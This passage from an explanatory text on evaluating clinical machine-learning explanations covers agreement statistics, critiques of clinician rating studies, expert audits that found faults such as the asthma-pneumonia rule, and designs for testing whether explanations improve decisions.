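They gave identical ratings 28 times, were one point apart 20 times and two points apart twice. The average distance is (20 × 1 + 2 × 2) / 50 = 0.48 points, and chance would give 0.69, so

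κ_w = 1 − 0.48 / 0.69 = 0.31

with linear weights. Quadratic weights give 0.37, and ordinary kappa on the same scale gives 0.26. The choice of cut-off matters even more. If the team counted a 2 ("slightly actionable") as favourable, the clinicians would agree 100% of the time, chance agreement would also be 100%, and kappa would be zero divided by zero.

Li, Gao and Yu (2023), in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, recalculated the agreement between a radiologist and a reference standard on whether liver tumours had responded to treatment. They got 0.57 without weights, 0.67 with linear weights and 0.75 with quadratic weights. For a second radiologist in another set of patients, weighting lowered the agreement, from 0.22 without weights to 0.20 with linear weights and 0.18 with quadratic weights. Because the weights change the result,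 *The impact of grey zones on the accuracy of agreement measures* warns against using the same set of verbal labels whatever the weights.

Vanbelle and colleagues recommend linear weights for studies of agreement, together with either raw agreement or the average distance between ratings, and reserve quadratic weights for studies of reliability. The average distance belongs in every report because a developer can understand "the doctors were on average half a point apart" without training in statistics.

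### More than two reviewers

| The ratings | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers, two categories or unordered ones | Cohen's kappa |
| Two reviewers, an ordered scale | Weighted kappa |
| Several reviewers, unordered categories, equal numbers of ratings | Fleiss's kappa |
| Several reviewers, an ordered scale or missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Approval of one item by a panel | Content validity index |

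**Fleiss's kappa** is based on the share of reviewer pairs that agree about each explanation. If six of eight doctors say that a chart prompted a check and two say that it did not, 16 of the 28 pairs agree, or 57%. The average of these shares replaces pₒ in the kappa formula, and chance agreement is calculated from how often the whole panel uses each answer. The reviewers need not be the same people for every explanation. One-sided ratings lower this kappa too, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises checking each category's contribution for signs of this problem.

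**Krippendorff's alpha** compares the disagreement within each explanation with the disagreement among all the ratings together:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, describe Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss's kappa as the most flexible measures for unordered categories. Alpha also works for ordered scales and incomplete data, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. It therefore suits the specimen protocol, in which each doctor rates only a third of the real charts. But it doesn't separate systematic differences from random ones. If one doctor always rates a point lower than everyone else, alpha falls just as it would if that doctor were careless.

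**The content validity index** is the share of experts who rate an item 3 or 4 out of 4. It comes from questionnaire design, where experts decide whether each question belongs. *Development and evaluation of the content validity, practicability and feasibility*, a study of an assessment tool for dementia care, requires an index of at least 0.78 when there are more than five experts. With eight doctors, at least seven must approve a chart for it to pass (0.88), because six would give only 0.75.

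A correction for chance exists here as well. *Development and validation of a skin health knowledge, attitudes, and behaviors questionnaire* uses

κ* = (I − P) / (1 − P), where P = N! / (A! (N − A)!) × 0.5ᴺ

I is the index, N the number of experts and A the number who approve. If seven out of eight approve, P is 0.03 and κ* is 0.87, almost the same as the uncorrected index of 0.875. The correction assumes that an expert who guesses is equally likely to approve or disapprove, so, unlike kappa, it does not penalise a panel that approves of everything. The index measures approval. It is a good way to decide which lines to keep on a chart, but a high value is not evidence that the doctors can tell a good chart from a bad one.

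Some teams report the share of items that every expert approved, which falls as the panel grows. If each doctor independently has a 90% chance of approving an item, all members of a five-person panel will approve it 59% of the time, but all members of a 24-person panel will do so only 8% of the time.

### The ratings in Pavia

The Pavia study of COVID-19 admissions shows how these measures work on real explanations. Bergomi and colleagues recruited five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. After a training video, they paired each infectious disease specialist with an emergency doctor of similar experience. Both members of a pair assessed the same ten patients, making 50 patients in total.

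For every patient, the clinicians saw three explanations in random order. One came from a Bayesian network, a transparent model that represents its inputs and the outcome as a diagram of linked probabilities. The others were SHAP and the small decision trees of AraucanaXAI, which the team had already checked for fidelity to the black-box model. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), the clinicians rated whether each explanation was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them "take a proper decision about the case at hand". Finally, they said whether they agreed with the prediction and which explanation suited the case best.

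SHAP was the most popular method, with 58 of the 100 choices. Infectious disease specialists chose it for 72% of their cases and emergency doctors for 44%. The emergency doctors chose AraucanaXAI for another 36%. One of them, who thought aloud while answering, liked its trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Clinicians with at least ten years of experience were almost evenly divided, with 48% for SHAP and 44% for AraucanaXAI.

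These percentages come from very few people. Each clinician's ten choices account for 20 percentage points of a specialty's total, so two emergency doctors who strongly preferred trees could produce the whole gap between 72% and 44%. When Bergomi and colleagues compared the ratings themselves, the specialties differed significantly only on the Bayesian network.

Weighted kappa was below 0.4 for every pair of doctors and every method, on both questions. A single low value would be weak evidence of poor agreement, since each pair shared only ten cases. For example, two doctors who agreed on six of ten yes-or-no ratings, each saying yes five times, would have a kappa of 0.2, with a confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. But there were 30 values, from five pairs, three methods and two questions, and if agreement had been good, some would almost certainly have been above 0.4.

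The low kappa values are compatible with the general liking for SHAP and do not show that the doctors disagreed about the methods. Kappa depends on whether two doctors give their higher and lower ratings to the same cases. If both gave SHAP a 5 or a 6 for every patient, in no particular pattern, they would agree that SHAP was good and still have a kappa near zero. However, the low values mean that one doctor's ratings are unreliable for picking out the patients for whom an explanation works badly.

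Ratings of the two statements were positively correlated, with coefficients above 0.45 in most groups. The main exception was AraucanaXAI among emergency doctors, at 0.17. Clinicians may well find an explanation easier to act on when it is easy to read. Both ratings may also reflect a clinician's general impression of the explanation.

### How much the 86% shows

The clinicians accepted 86 of the 100 predictions, including at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. Individual clinicians' acceptance rates ranged from 70% to 100%. If the 14 rejections were split evenly between right and wrong predictions, the clinicians accepted wrong predictions as often as right ones.

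Bergomi and colleagues see a risk of automation bias. The figure is consistent with that, but the design can't confirm it, because nobody recorded the clinicians' own decisions before they saw the prediction. If they would have agreed with the model on 80 of the 100 assessments when working alone, the predictions and explanations together changed at most a small number of decisions, and most of the "acceptance" was coincidence. If they would have agreed on only 55, the influence was large and worrying. The study also had no comparison cases without an explanation.

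The order of the cases may also have raised acceptance. The correct predictions came first, so each clinician had seen the model succeed five times before it failed, which could have built trust. The cases the model got wrong were also harder, which may have raised acceptance too.

The two clinicians who thought aloud both accepted 90% of the predictions. One spent longer studying the patient's details in the later cases, where the predictions were wrong, but did not reject more of them. The two spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree. The researchers suggest that the effort of reading a tree might encourage critical thought. If so, the method that clinicians found easiest might also protect them least from accepting wrong predictions, but the study did not test this.

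### Five clinicians and a mean of 4.60

In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) built models to classify whether patients' diabetes was in remission after weight-loss surgery. Five clinicians from one institution rated the SHAP explanations on seven items. The item on how well the leading factors fitted clinical experience had the highest average rating, 4.60 (standard deviation 0.55).

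The usual 95% interval for a mean is

4.60 ± 2.78 × 0.55 / √5 = 4.60 ± 0.68

or about 3.9 to 5.3, on a scale that appears to end at 5. The impossible upper limit arises because the formula assumes a symmetrical spread of ratings, and these are squeezed against the top of the scale. Only one set of five whole-number ratings gives that mean and standard deviation, namely three 5s and two 4s. Writing them out would have been shorter and clearer. All five clinicians approved, and the 95% interval for the share of such clinicians who would approve runs from 48% to 100%. If one of the 5s had been a 3, the mean would have dropped to 4.20.

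Another item shows how different sets of ratings can produce the same mean and standard deviation. The SHAP summary plot, which shows every patient as a dot, scored 3.60 ± 0.89 for interpretability. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 2 would give these figures, and so would 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3. A developer would respond differently to a panel where four clinicians find the plot readable and one objects than to a panel where most are lukewarm.

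Algeffari and colleagues describe the ratings as hypothesis-generating, which is fair. The comments are more informative than the averages. Two clinicians said that the summary plot needed further explanation, and an endocrinologist warned that colleagues might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect.

The high rating for clinical fit also needs careful interpretation. The clinicians endorsed several factors, including HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. Because remission is defined partly by a current HbA1c below 6.5%, it was to be expected that this factor would fit their experience. Algeffari and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, but readers can't detect it from a panel's score alone.

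### Ten clinicians and fifteen interviews

The cholesterol counterfactual discussed earlier came from a pilot in which Hossain and colleagues asked ten cardiologists and internists to rate explanations for three patients, from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful). The intervals below assume one score per clinician.

| Explanation | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP global plot | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.1 to 4.9 |
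| Counterfactual | 4.2 | 0.6 | 3.8 to 4.6 |
| LIME | 3.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 to 3.7 |

The pilot supports the conclusion that these clinicians found LIME less useful than SHAP and counterfactuals, but it gives little reason to rank SHAP first. The clinicians also saw a fourth format, a SHAP chart for the individual patient, but the paper reports no rating for it. The highest-rated plot is a global explanation, so the results don't show how useful the clinicians found SHAP for individual patients.

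Hossain and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 and call the agreement substantial. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because ten scores per format with the means and standard deviations above would give an alpha of only about 0.45, if the steps of the scale are treated as equal. The published value must therefore depend on something else, perhaps differences between the three patients or the missing fourth format. Alpha also rises when the formats differ sharply in popularity, so clinicians who all prefer a bar chart to LIME can have a high alpha without agreeing on which patients' explanations are sound. Even strong agreement would not make the ratings right, since the clinicians gave 4.2 to counterfactuals whose causal claim nobody had tested.

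*Prescribing a dose of transparency* reports interviews with 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. Each saw three explanations of a model's prediction of worsening heart failure for the same patient: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a short text rule produced by a method called Anchors. Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first. Two ranked Anchors first, and ten ranked it last.

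When people rank options instead of rating them, Kendall's W measures their agreement, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. The published average ranks of 1.26, 2.20 and 2.53 give a W of about 0.43. This is moderate, because the staff largely agreed on the best option but less on the order of the other two. The paper also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.815, which measures how consistently two researchers coded the interview transcripts, not agreement among clinicians.

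The interviews covered only one patient, so they could not show whether SHAP would remain the favourite for an unusual case, but they do give reasons for the experts' ratings. Six people at first read the rows of the counterfactual table as measurements over time. One cardiologist feared that a row with a higher haemoglobin value might prompt someone to give a transfusion, "which wouldn't be the right step". Ten people found the Anchors rule too simple to add to what they already knew.

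SHAP came first in Pavia, in the pilot and in the interviews, and the Dutch clinicians described earlier also tended to prefer it. This is reasonable evidence that clinicians like SHAP. But it was usually shown as a bar chart, while the alternatives were shown as trees, tables or text, so some of the preference may be for bar charts. The interviewees specifically praised the bars and colours.

### Why reviewers disagree

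Bergomi and colleagues suggest that clinicians may inherently differ in how they judge explanations. This is one of several possible causes of low agreement, and different causes need different remedies.

| Cause | Typical sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided ratings | High raw agreement with low kappa | Calculate agreement on each answer |
| Strict and generous reviewers | One doctor is nearly always lower | Compare the doctors' averages |
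| A vague question | Doctors do not repeat their own ratings | Show a few charts twice |
| A misread explanation | Comments describe something the chart does not show | Ask doctors what the chart means |
| Different practice | Ratings divide by specialty or hospital | Compare agreement within and between groups |
| A poor explanation | Disagreement gathers on certain charts | Explain the same cases another way |

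The repeated charts help show whether disagreement comes from the question or from the doctors. Suppose two doctors give the same rating to 60% of the charts. If each doctor repeats only 65% of their own ratings a week later, they disagree with each other hardly more than with themselves, and the question or the scale is probably the cause. A doctor asked "Is this explanation useful?" may think of the night shift on one occasion and of teaching students on the next. If each doctor repeats 95% of their ratings, the question means something definite to each of them, and the disagreement reflects a difference between the doctors.

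The disagreement may then reflect a real difference in practice. The next steps that the doctors wrote down before seeing the chart can help show whether it does. If intensive care doctors wrote "move the patient now" and ward doctors wrote "repeat the observations in an hour", they are making different decisions, and the same chart can be actionable for one group and useless to the other. The remedy is to report the groups' ratings separately, and perhaps to give the groups different displays.

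Doctors may all agree that an explanation is poor, but they will disagree if it is ambiguous and each interprets it differently. For example, a red patch on an X-ray may impress a doctor who assumes that the network detected pneumonia and annoy one who notices the surgical drain underneath. If the same doctors agree more when they answer the same question about the same patient with a clearer explanation, the original explanation probably caused the disagreement.

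The Pavia data can't separate these causes. Each pair had one clinician from each specialty, so any difference between the two people was also a difference between two departments, and no clinician rated a case twice. Pairing some clinicians within their own specialty and repeating two or three cases would have taken little extra work.

It also helps to plan the number of observers and cases in advance. Vanbelle and colleagues simulated a study with a three-point scale, a true quadratic kappa of 0.75 and a target confidence interval no wider than 0.20. With five observers, 30 cases met this target in 81% of the simulations and 50 cases met it in 99%. One-sided ratings would require more cases.

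### When a majority vote is defensible

Researchers often combine a panel's ratings into a single verdict by majority vote. This makes sense when the question has a right answer, the reviewers judge independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. The question "Could a living patient have this altered record?" has a right answer. If five doctors judge independently and each has a 70% chance of answering correctly, the majority will be correct 84% of the time. If the record is deceptive and each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be correct 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one doctor.

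Independence is the condition that fails most easily. Kowalska and colleagues point out that a high kappa can mean that both examiners are accurate or that both make the same mistake. If every member of a panel misreads SHAP values as treatment effects, their unanimous vote is not evidence that this reading is correct.

A majority vote makes less sense for a question such as "Would this chart help you decide?", because different answers can all be true. If 14 ward doctors say yes and ten intensive care doctors say no, the vote would rate the chart as helpful, which is wrong for the intensive care doctors. The team should report how each group answered.

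The definition of a majority also needs checking. Vanbelle and colleagues note that researchers can define agreement among three observers as agreement between at least two of them. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of three people always give the same answer, so a study using this definition would report 100% agreement even if all three answered at random.

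## Using experts to find faults in a model

Besides rating an explanation, clinicians can use it to examine what the model has learned and whether that is medically sound. Average ratings matter little here, because one clinician who notices a dangerous pattern is enough to find a fault, provided that a test then confirms it.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, ranking patients correctly 86% of the time on one dataset, compared with 77% for logistic regression. But a less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned a rule that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk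 of dying from pneumonia.

The rule was true of the records because patients with asthma who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of the asthma patients would die if treated at home, that intensive care reduces this to 5%, and that 11% of all other patients die. For the asthma patients, the records show only the 5%, so an accurate model will rate them as safer than average. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, the asthma patients would lose the treatment that had made them look safe, and 20% of them would die.

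The model's rule about asthma would look wrong to anyone with medical training, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Explaining why the records supported the rule also required knowing how hospitals treated pneumonia patients who had asthma. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those records would have contained the same pattern.

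The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, in which a person could change the weight for asthma.

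Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to 14,199 of the patients with a newer kind of transparent model, a generalised additive model. It adds up a separate curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs:

log-odds of death = baseline + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each curve shows how many points an input adds at each of its values. A total of −2.2 points corresponds to a 10% risk, and one more point raises the risk to 23%. The model ranked patients correctly 86% of the time, compared with 84% for logistic regression and 85% for a random forest on the same data.

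Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. An expert can delete the asthma term or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting it treats asthma as having no effect, which probably still understates the risk. Changing it requires a number that can't be obtained from the records.

The curves also showed other suspicious patterns. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, and the researchers found that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because somebody had coded every normal rate as zero. A post-hoc explanation of a black box might have revealed the same patterns, but the researchers would first have had to check that it was faithful to the model.

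Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. But it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### Eighteen risk functions removed

Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) made this kind of inspection a formal step in *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*. They built the same type of model at the University Hospital Münster in Germany to predict whether a patient leaving intensive care would return or die within three days, which happened after 5.7% of 15,589 stays. Of the model's 85 curves, which the researchers call risk functions, 80 used one input each and five used two.

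Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected all 85 functions in four hours, about three minutes each. They had agreed beforehand on four problems to look for, and a function could have more than one.

| Problem | Functions with the problem | Functions removed for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces a disparity in health care | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects how the data were collected | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
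| Can't be interpreted | 17 | 10 |

The team found a problem in 33 functions, removed 18 of them and kept the other 15. In the clearest case, histograms of results from a blood-clotting test, the partial thromboplastin time, showed that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019, so what the model had learned from earlier years no longer applied. The team removed all five functions that used the test.

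The next table shows what happened to accuracy. Its last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many of a model's alarms are correct at different thresholds. A model that guessed at random would score about 0.06.

| Version | Functions | Patients ranked correctly | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single inputs only | 80 | 68.1% | 0.130 |
| Pairs added | 85 | 64.6% | 0.113 |
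| After inspection | 67 | 68.0% | 0.119 |

The experts removed a fifth of the functions without obvious harm to accuracy. Hegselmann and colleagues go further and conclude that inspection improved performance. But adding the pairs had made the model worse, and the team removed all five because nobody could interpret them. Compared with the version that never had pairs, the inspected model was no better at ranking patients and had a slightly lower precision-recall area. The standard deviations were around 0.02, so none of these differences is clear.

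Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of such repairs. Deleting the asthma term from the pneumonia model would make it safer to use, but probably slightly less accurate on the old records, in which asthma patients did do well.

Deciding which functions to remove was the hardest part, since most looked at least slightly odd. The team kept the curve for age even though nobody could explain its peak at 60. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would often have chosen differently. *An Evaluation of the Doctor Interpretability of GA2Ms*, an earlier study of doctors reading such models, found that interpretability depends on how complex the curves are.

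### Altering a picture until the answer changes

Researchers can train a generative model, a network that produces images, to alter a picture until an image classifier's output changes. Experts then compare the versions and describe the differences. This method is useful because an image classifier has no curves to inspect, and a heatmap shows only which parts of the picture affected the output.

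In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used experts to look for faults in five classifiers that try to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless growths that look like it. Two of the five came from phone apps. The work later appeared in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

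During training, the generative model tries to minimise

realism error + classifier error + 3 × reconstruction error

The realism error is high if a second network can distinguish the altered picture from a real photograph. The classifier error is high if the classifier doesn't give the requested answer. The reconstruction error is high if the generative model can't turn the altered picture back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. An earlier version of the method used a weight of 100 instead of 3. DeGrave and colleagues lowered it until people could see the differences, so what the experts could find depended partly on this setting.

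For each photograph, the generative model made one version that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, independently compared the versions of 192 photographs for each classifier. The researchers randomised the order and didn't reveal which version was which. The dermatologists said which looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After each had assessed 100 pairs, the researchers grouped the descriptions into a list to speed up the rest, but the dermatologists could still add to it. Starting with free text was sensible because a ready-made list would have steered them towards faults people already suspected.

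In most pairs, the dermatologists noted that the lesion was darker in one picture than in the other. Four of the classifiers consistently treated a darker lesion as more suspicious, as a dermatologist would. The fifth did the opposite on pictures taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, but it had never trained on such pictures. The classifiers also responded to things outside the lesion, including hair, skin texture and a pink tint across the whole picture. Darker surrounding skin made a prediction of malignancy more likely. The generative model may change skin tone and lighting together, so the researchers couldn't tell which was responsible, but either would be worrying.

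DeGrave and colleagues tested only the pink tint separately. They used ordinary colour editing to shift the tint of 20,260 images and ran them through the classifiers again. Pinker images shifted the output of the classifier DeepDerm towards benign and that of Scanoma, one of the phone apps, towards malignant, as the earlier altered pictures had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports the method in general but doesn't confirm the findings about hair or texture. The researchers had no reliable way to change most other attributes one at a time.

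Image generation has improved since then. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* uses diffusion models, a newer type of generative model, to add signs of disease to a picture of a healthy retina while preserving the patient's own blood vessels. Experts found the results realistic. Realistic pictures are easier to compare, but they can still mislead if they include a change that the classifier ignores.

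### Audit and discovery

A strange pattern may be a fault in the model or a medical fact that nobody has noticed. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, looked for both. Their generative model has many settings, each of which changes one attribute of a picture. Software turns each setting up and down and keeps those that often move the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15. The experts therefore see one attribute change at a time, whereas the dermatologists had to distinguish several that changed together.

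The team applied the method to eight tasks using chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and photographs of the front of the eye. An ophthalmologist or a chest radiologist named what was changing, then discussed the possible reasons with machine learning engineers and social scientists. The panel worked towards a consensus, so the study doesn't show how much its members would have agreed independently. Some members had also developed the models. An audit needs people who know how the data were collected, although having developers on the panel would be a conflict of interest in a rating study.

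| What changed in the picture | Prediction that became more likely | The panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Spokes in the lens of the eye | Cataract | A known sign |
| Thicker eyeliner | Low haemoglobin | Both are linked to sex and age |
| Exposure of the X-ray | Abnormal chest | Sicker patients more often have portable X-rays, which vary in quality |
| Paler eyelid margin | High blood sugar | Possibly a gland disease linked to diabetes |
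| More visible vessels behind the retina | Male sex | The opposite of earlier research, perhaps because of the dataset |

The cataract result was a check that the method could find something already known, while the eyelid result might be a discovery. The eyeliner and X-ray results are audit findings, and the panel wanted developers to deal with such patterns before anyone used the models.

Lang and colleagues compared these interpretations with published research and with the make-up of their datasets. They also found that thicker eyeliner made the classifier more likely to predict that the person was female, which fits the panel's account. They present the interpretations as hypotheses for future studies to test. The eyelid hypothesis has a particularly weak basis because the blood-sugar classifier ranked people correctly only 70% of the time, short of the roughly 80% the team had intended.

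### Faults that nobody suspects

In these studies, nobody knew in advance what faults the models contained, so the results can't show how many the experts missed. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted the faults themselves. In one experiment they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all the youngest children, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other children's X-rays made it assign more than 85% of them to the youngest group. In other versions they used a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag.

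When an X-ray carried the tag, heatmaps of the faulty network generally highlighted it. But heatmaps of networks that didn't rely on the tag also tended to highlight it, which could lead a reviewer to reject a sound model. If none of the X-rays under review carried the tag, the heatmaps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. Heatmaps were also unreliable for detecting that a network relied on the blurred background, even for someone who knew to look for it.

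Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identified dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some received a warning about possible false signals. The table gives the median answers. "Concepts" refers to a method that measures how much a model depends on an idea the user specifies, such as stripes. "Training images" refers to a method that shows which training examples most influenced the prediction.

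| Model and warning | No explanation | Heatmap | Concepts | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, no warning | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Faulty, no warning | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sound, warning | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Faulty, warning | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered people's ratings of the faulty model, but only to 3, the middle of the scale. Only the group given both a warning and the concept method rejected the model, and that method requires someone to name the suspected feature in advance. Doctors looking at X-rays might do better than these participants because they know that a hospital tag doesn't indicate bone age, but the study didn't test this.

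*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown false signals. However, it scores the explanation methods, and a busy reviewer can miss the necessary information even when an explanation contains it. The dermatologists noticed the pink tint without being told to look for it, so altered pictures may work better than heatmaps for this purpose. A trial with planted faults would show whether they do.

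Until then, a panel should have a written list of possible sources of error, such as printed text, scanner type, missing tests and changes in how staff measure things, and should see cases that contain them. Brankovic and colleagues also recommend comparing the values of the most influential inputs in correct and incorrect predictions. If most of the invented ward model's false alarms had a normal lactate, the panel would know to check how the model uses lactate.

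### Invented stories and rejected facts

Experts can easily explain things that aren't true. The Münster team admitted to making up explanations for risk functions without clear evidence. They also tended to assume that the algorithm had found something real when a function was hard to understand.

Lang and colleagues found that a thicker corneal arcus, a pale ring in the eye that becomes more common with age, made a prediction of high blood sugar less likely. This surprised the expert panel, because this measure of blood sugar tends to rise with age. The panel then suggested that the sickest patients had left the screening programme, so the older people who remained were unusually healthy. That may be correct, but if the ring had made the prediction more likely, the panel could have explained that by age. Experts' explanation of a result is not evidence when they could also have explained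 the opposite result.

A higher collarbone on the X-ray made a classifier less likely to predict that the patient was Black. The panel first thought of portable X-rays, which tend to show the collarbone higher, but expected these to be more common among Black patients, which would have had the opposite effect. Curvature of the spine would also have had the opposite effect. An unusual mix of patients in the training data might account for the result, but Lang and colleagues concluded that they did not yet have a complete explanation.

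The opposite mistake is to reject a true pattern because it is unfamiliar. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumped slightly at age 67. Caruana and colleagues point out that many patients in the 1990s would have retired at around 65, which could have affected their insurance and how soon they sought care. A doctor might dismiss the jump as noise because nothing in the body changes at 67. The Münster team removed ten functions at least partly because it couldn't interpret them, and some of those may have been accurate.

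If experts can't explain a pattern, they should test it before anyone deletes it. If the model has to go into use before this testing is done, the most urgent patterns are those that lower the predicted risk for a group of patients, because those patients could be denied care.

### Testing a suspected fault

Suppose that a doctor reviewing the invented ward model notices that it adds 8 points for a normal lactate. The doctor suspects that the model treats the ordering of the test as a danger sign. The team can test this in four steps:

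1. **State the fault.** The model raises the risk whenever a lactate result is present, because worried staff order the test.
2. **Predict what follows.** Deleting a normal result from a record should lower the output. In a hospital that tests everyone, the model should overestimate the risk of patients with normal results. The team writes this down before looking at any new data.
3. **Test the model.** The developer deletes normal results from a set of records and runs the model again. This shows what the model does, but not whether it is wrong.
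4. **Test the medical claim on new patients.** The team obtains records from a hospital that measures lactate in everyone.

Suppose 400 patients at the new hospital have a normal lactate. The model gives them an average risk of 18% with the result in the record and 10% without it, and 36 of them (9%) deteriorate. The 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 12%, so the 10% prediction fits and the 18% prediction is far too high. If the new hospital's patients were just healthier, both predictions would probably be too high. If about 72 patients (18%) had deteriorated, the doctor's suspicion would have been wrong, and the model should keep the 8 points that the result adds.

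New data can test a suspected cause only if they differ from the old data in that cause. Caruana and colleagues suggest retraining on another sample to see whether a second jump in risk, at age 86, persists. That would help if the jump were an accident of the sample, but not if doctors everywhere treated patients over 85 differently. To test the eyeliner finding, researchers could compare women of the same age who do and don't wear eyeliner. If eyeliner only stands in for sex and age, the two groups should have similar haemoglobin levels.

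Some faults can't be tested this way. To measure the true risk that asthma poses, researchers would need similar patients who did not receive intensive care, and withholding it would be unethical. They could look for hospitals with different admission practices. If there are none, the experts have to rely on medical knowledge, and the team should record the repair as a judgement.

After any repair, the team has to inspect the whole model again. Caruana and colleagues warn that when researchers remove an input and retrain, the curves for related inputs can change. A pneumonia model retrained without asthma as an input might learn that wheezing lowers the risk of death.

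## Testing whether explanations improve clinical decisions

A panel's high rating of the invented patient's chart shows that its members like the chart, but a hospital needs to know whether doctors who see it make better decisions than doctors who see only the 34%. Ratings are a poor guide to this. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues report in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that how useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how far the explanations influenced their prescriptions in the intensive care experiment in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*.

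### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

| Level | Who takes part | Task | Example for the ward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A formal measure that stands in for quality | A count of the lines on the chart |
| Human-grounded | Anyone, including lay people | A simplified task | Predict the model's output for a new patient from its chart |
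| Application-grounded | The intended users | The real task, or part of it | Night doctors decide whether to call intensive care |

The first level suits methods that are still immature, or measures that earlier studies with people have validated. The second level costs less than recruiting specialists and suits general questions, such as which explanations people can understand under time pressure. In one standard task, people see two explanations and choose the better one.

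Rating explanations on a panel is a simplified task, even when every member is a doctor, because doctors don't rate charts on a ward. An experiment on stored records can still reach the third level if the doctors make the clinical decision, since Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a shortened version of the real task.

They also argue that the evaluation should match the claim. A team that claims to improve care needs the third level of evaluation, but one that only claims to compute SHAP values faster can test that without doctors. They consider it an open problem which of the simpler measures predict success in real use.

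### Alone, with the prediction, with the explanation

In the basic design, a doctor decides about each case three times, first alone, then with the model's prediction, and then with the explanation as well. The change from the first decision to the second is the effect of the prediction, and the change from the second to the third is the effect of the explanation. A team that shows the prediction and the explanation together can measure only their joint effect.

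As in an expert review, the cases must include right and wrong predictions. For comparison, some doctors should look at the patient again without seeing the explanation. Instead of having doctors look twice, the team can randomly assign them to see predictions with or without explanations. This takes more doctors because some are better than others to begin with.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by people. For the invented patient, such an explanation might be a colleague's note that reads, "Breathing fast, lactate up, I'd worry about sepsis." If the note improves decisions and the chart does not, the problem is the chart. If neither does, the doctors may already have known everything they could learn from an explanation.

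### Reliance on right and wrong advice

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows it | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| The doctor does not follow it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Over-reliance differs slightly from automation bias, the tendency to accept advice without enough checking. A doctor may check carefully and still follow wrong advice because the case is hard. The doctor's initial decision, made without the model, helps to tell these apart, because a doctor who was already wrong did not get the error from the model.

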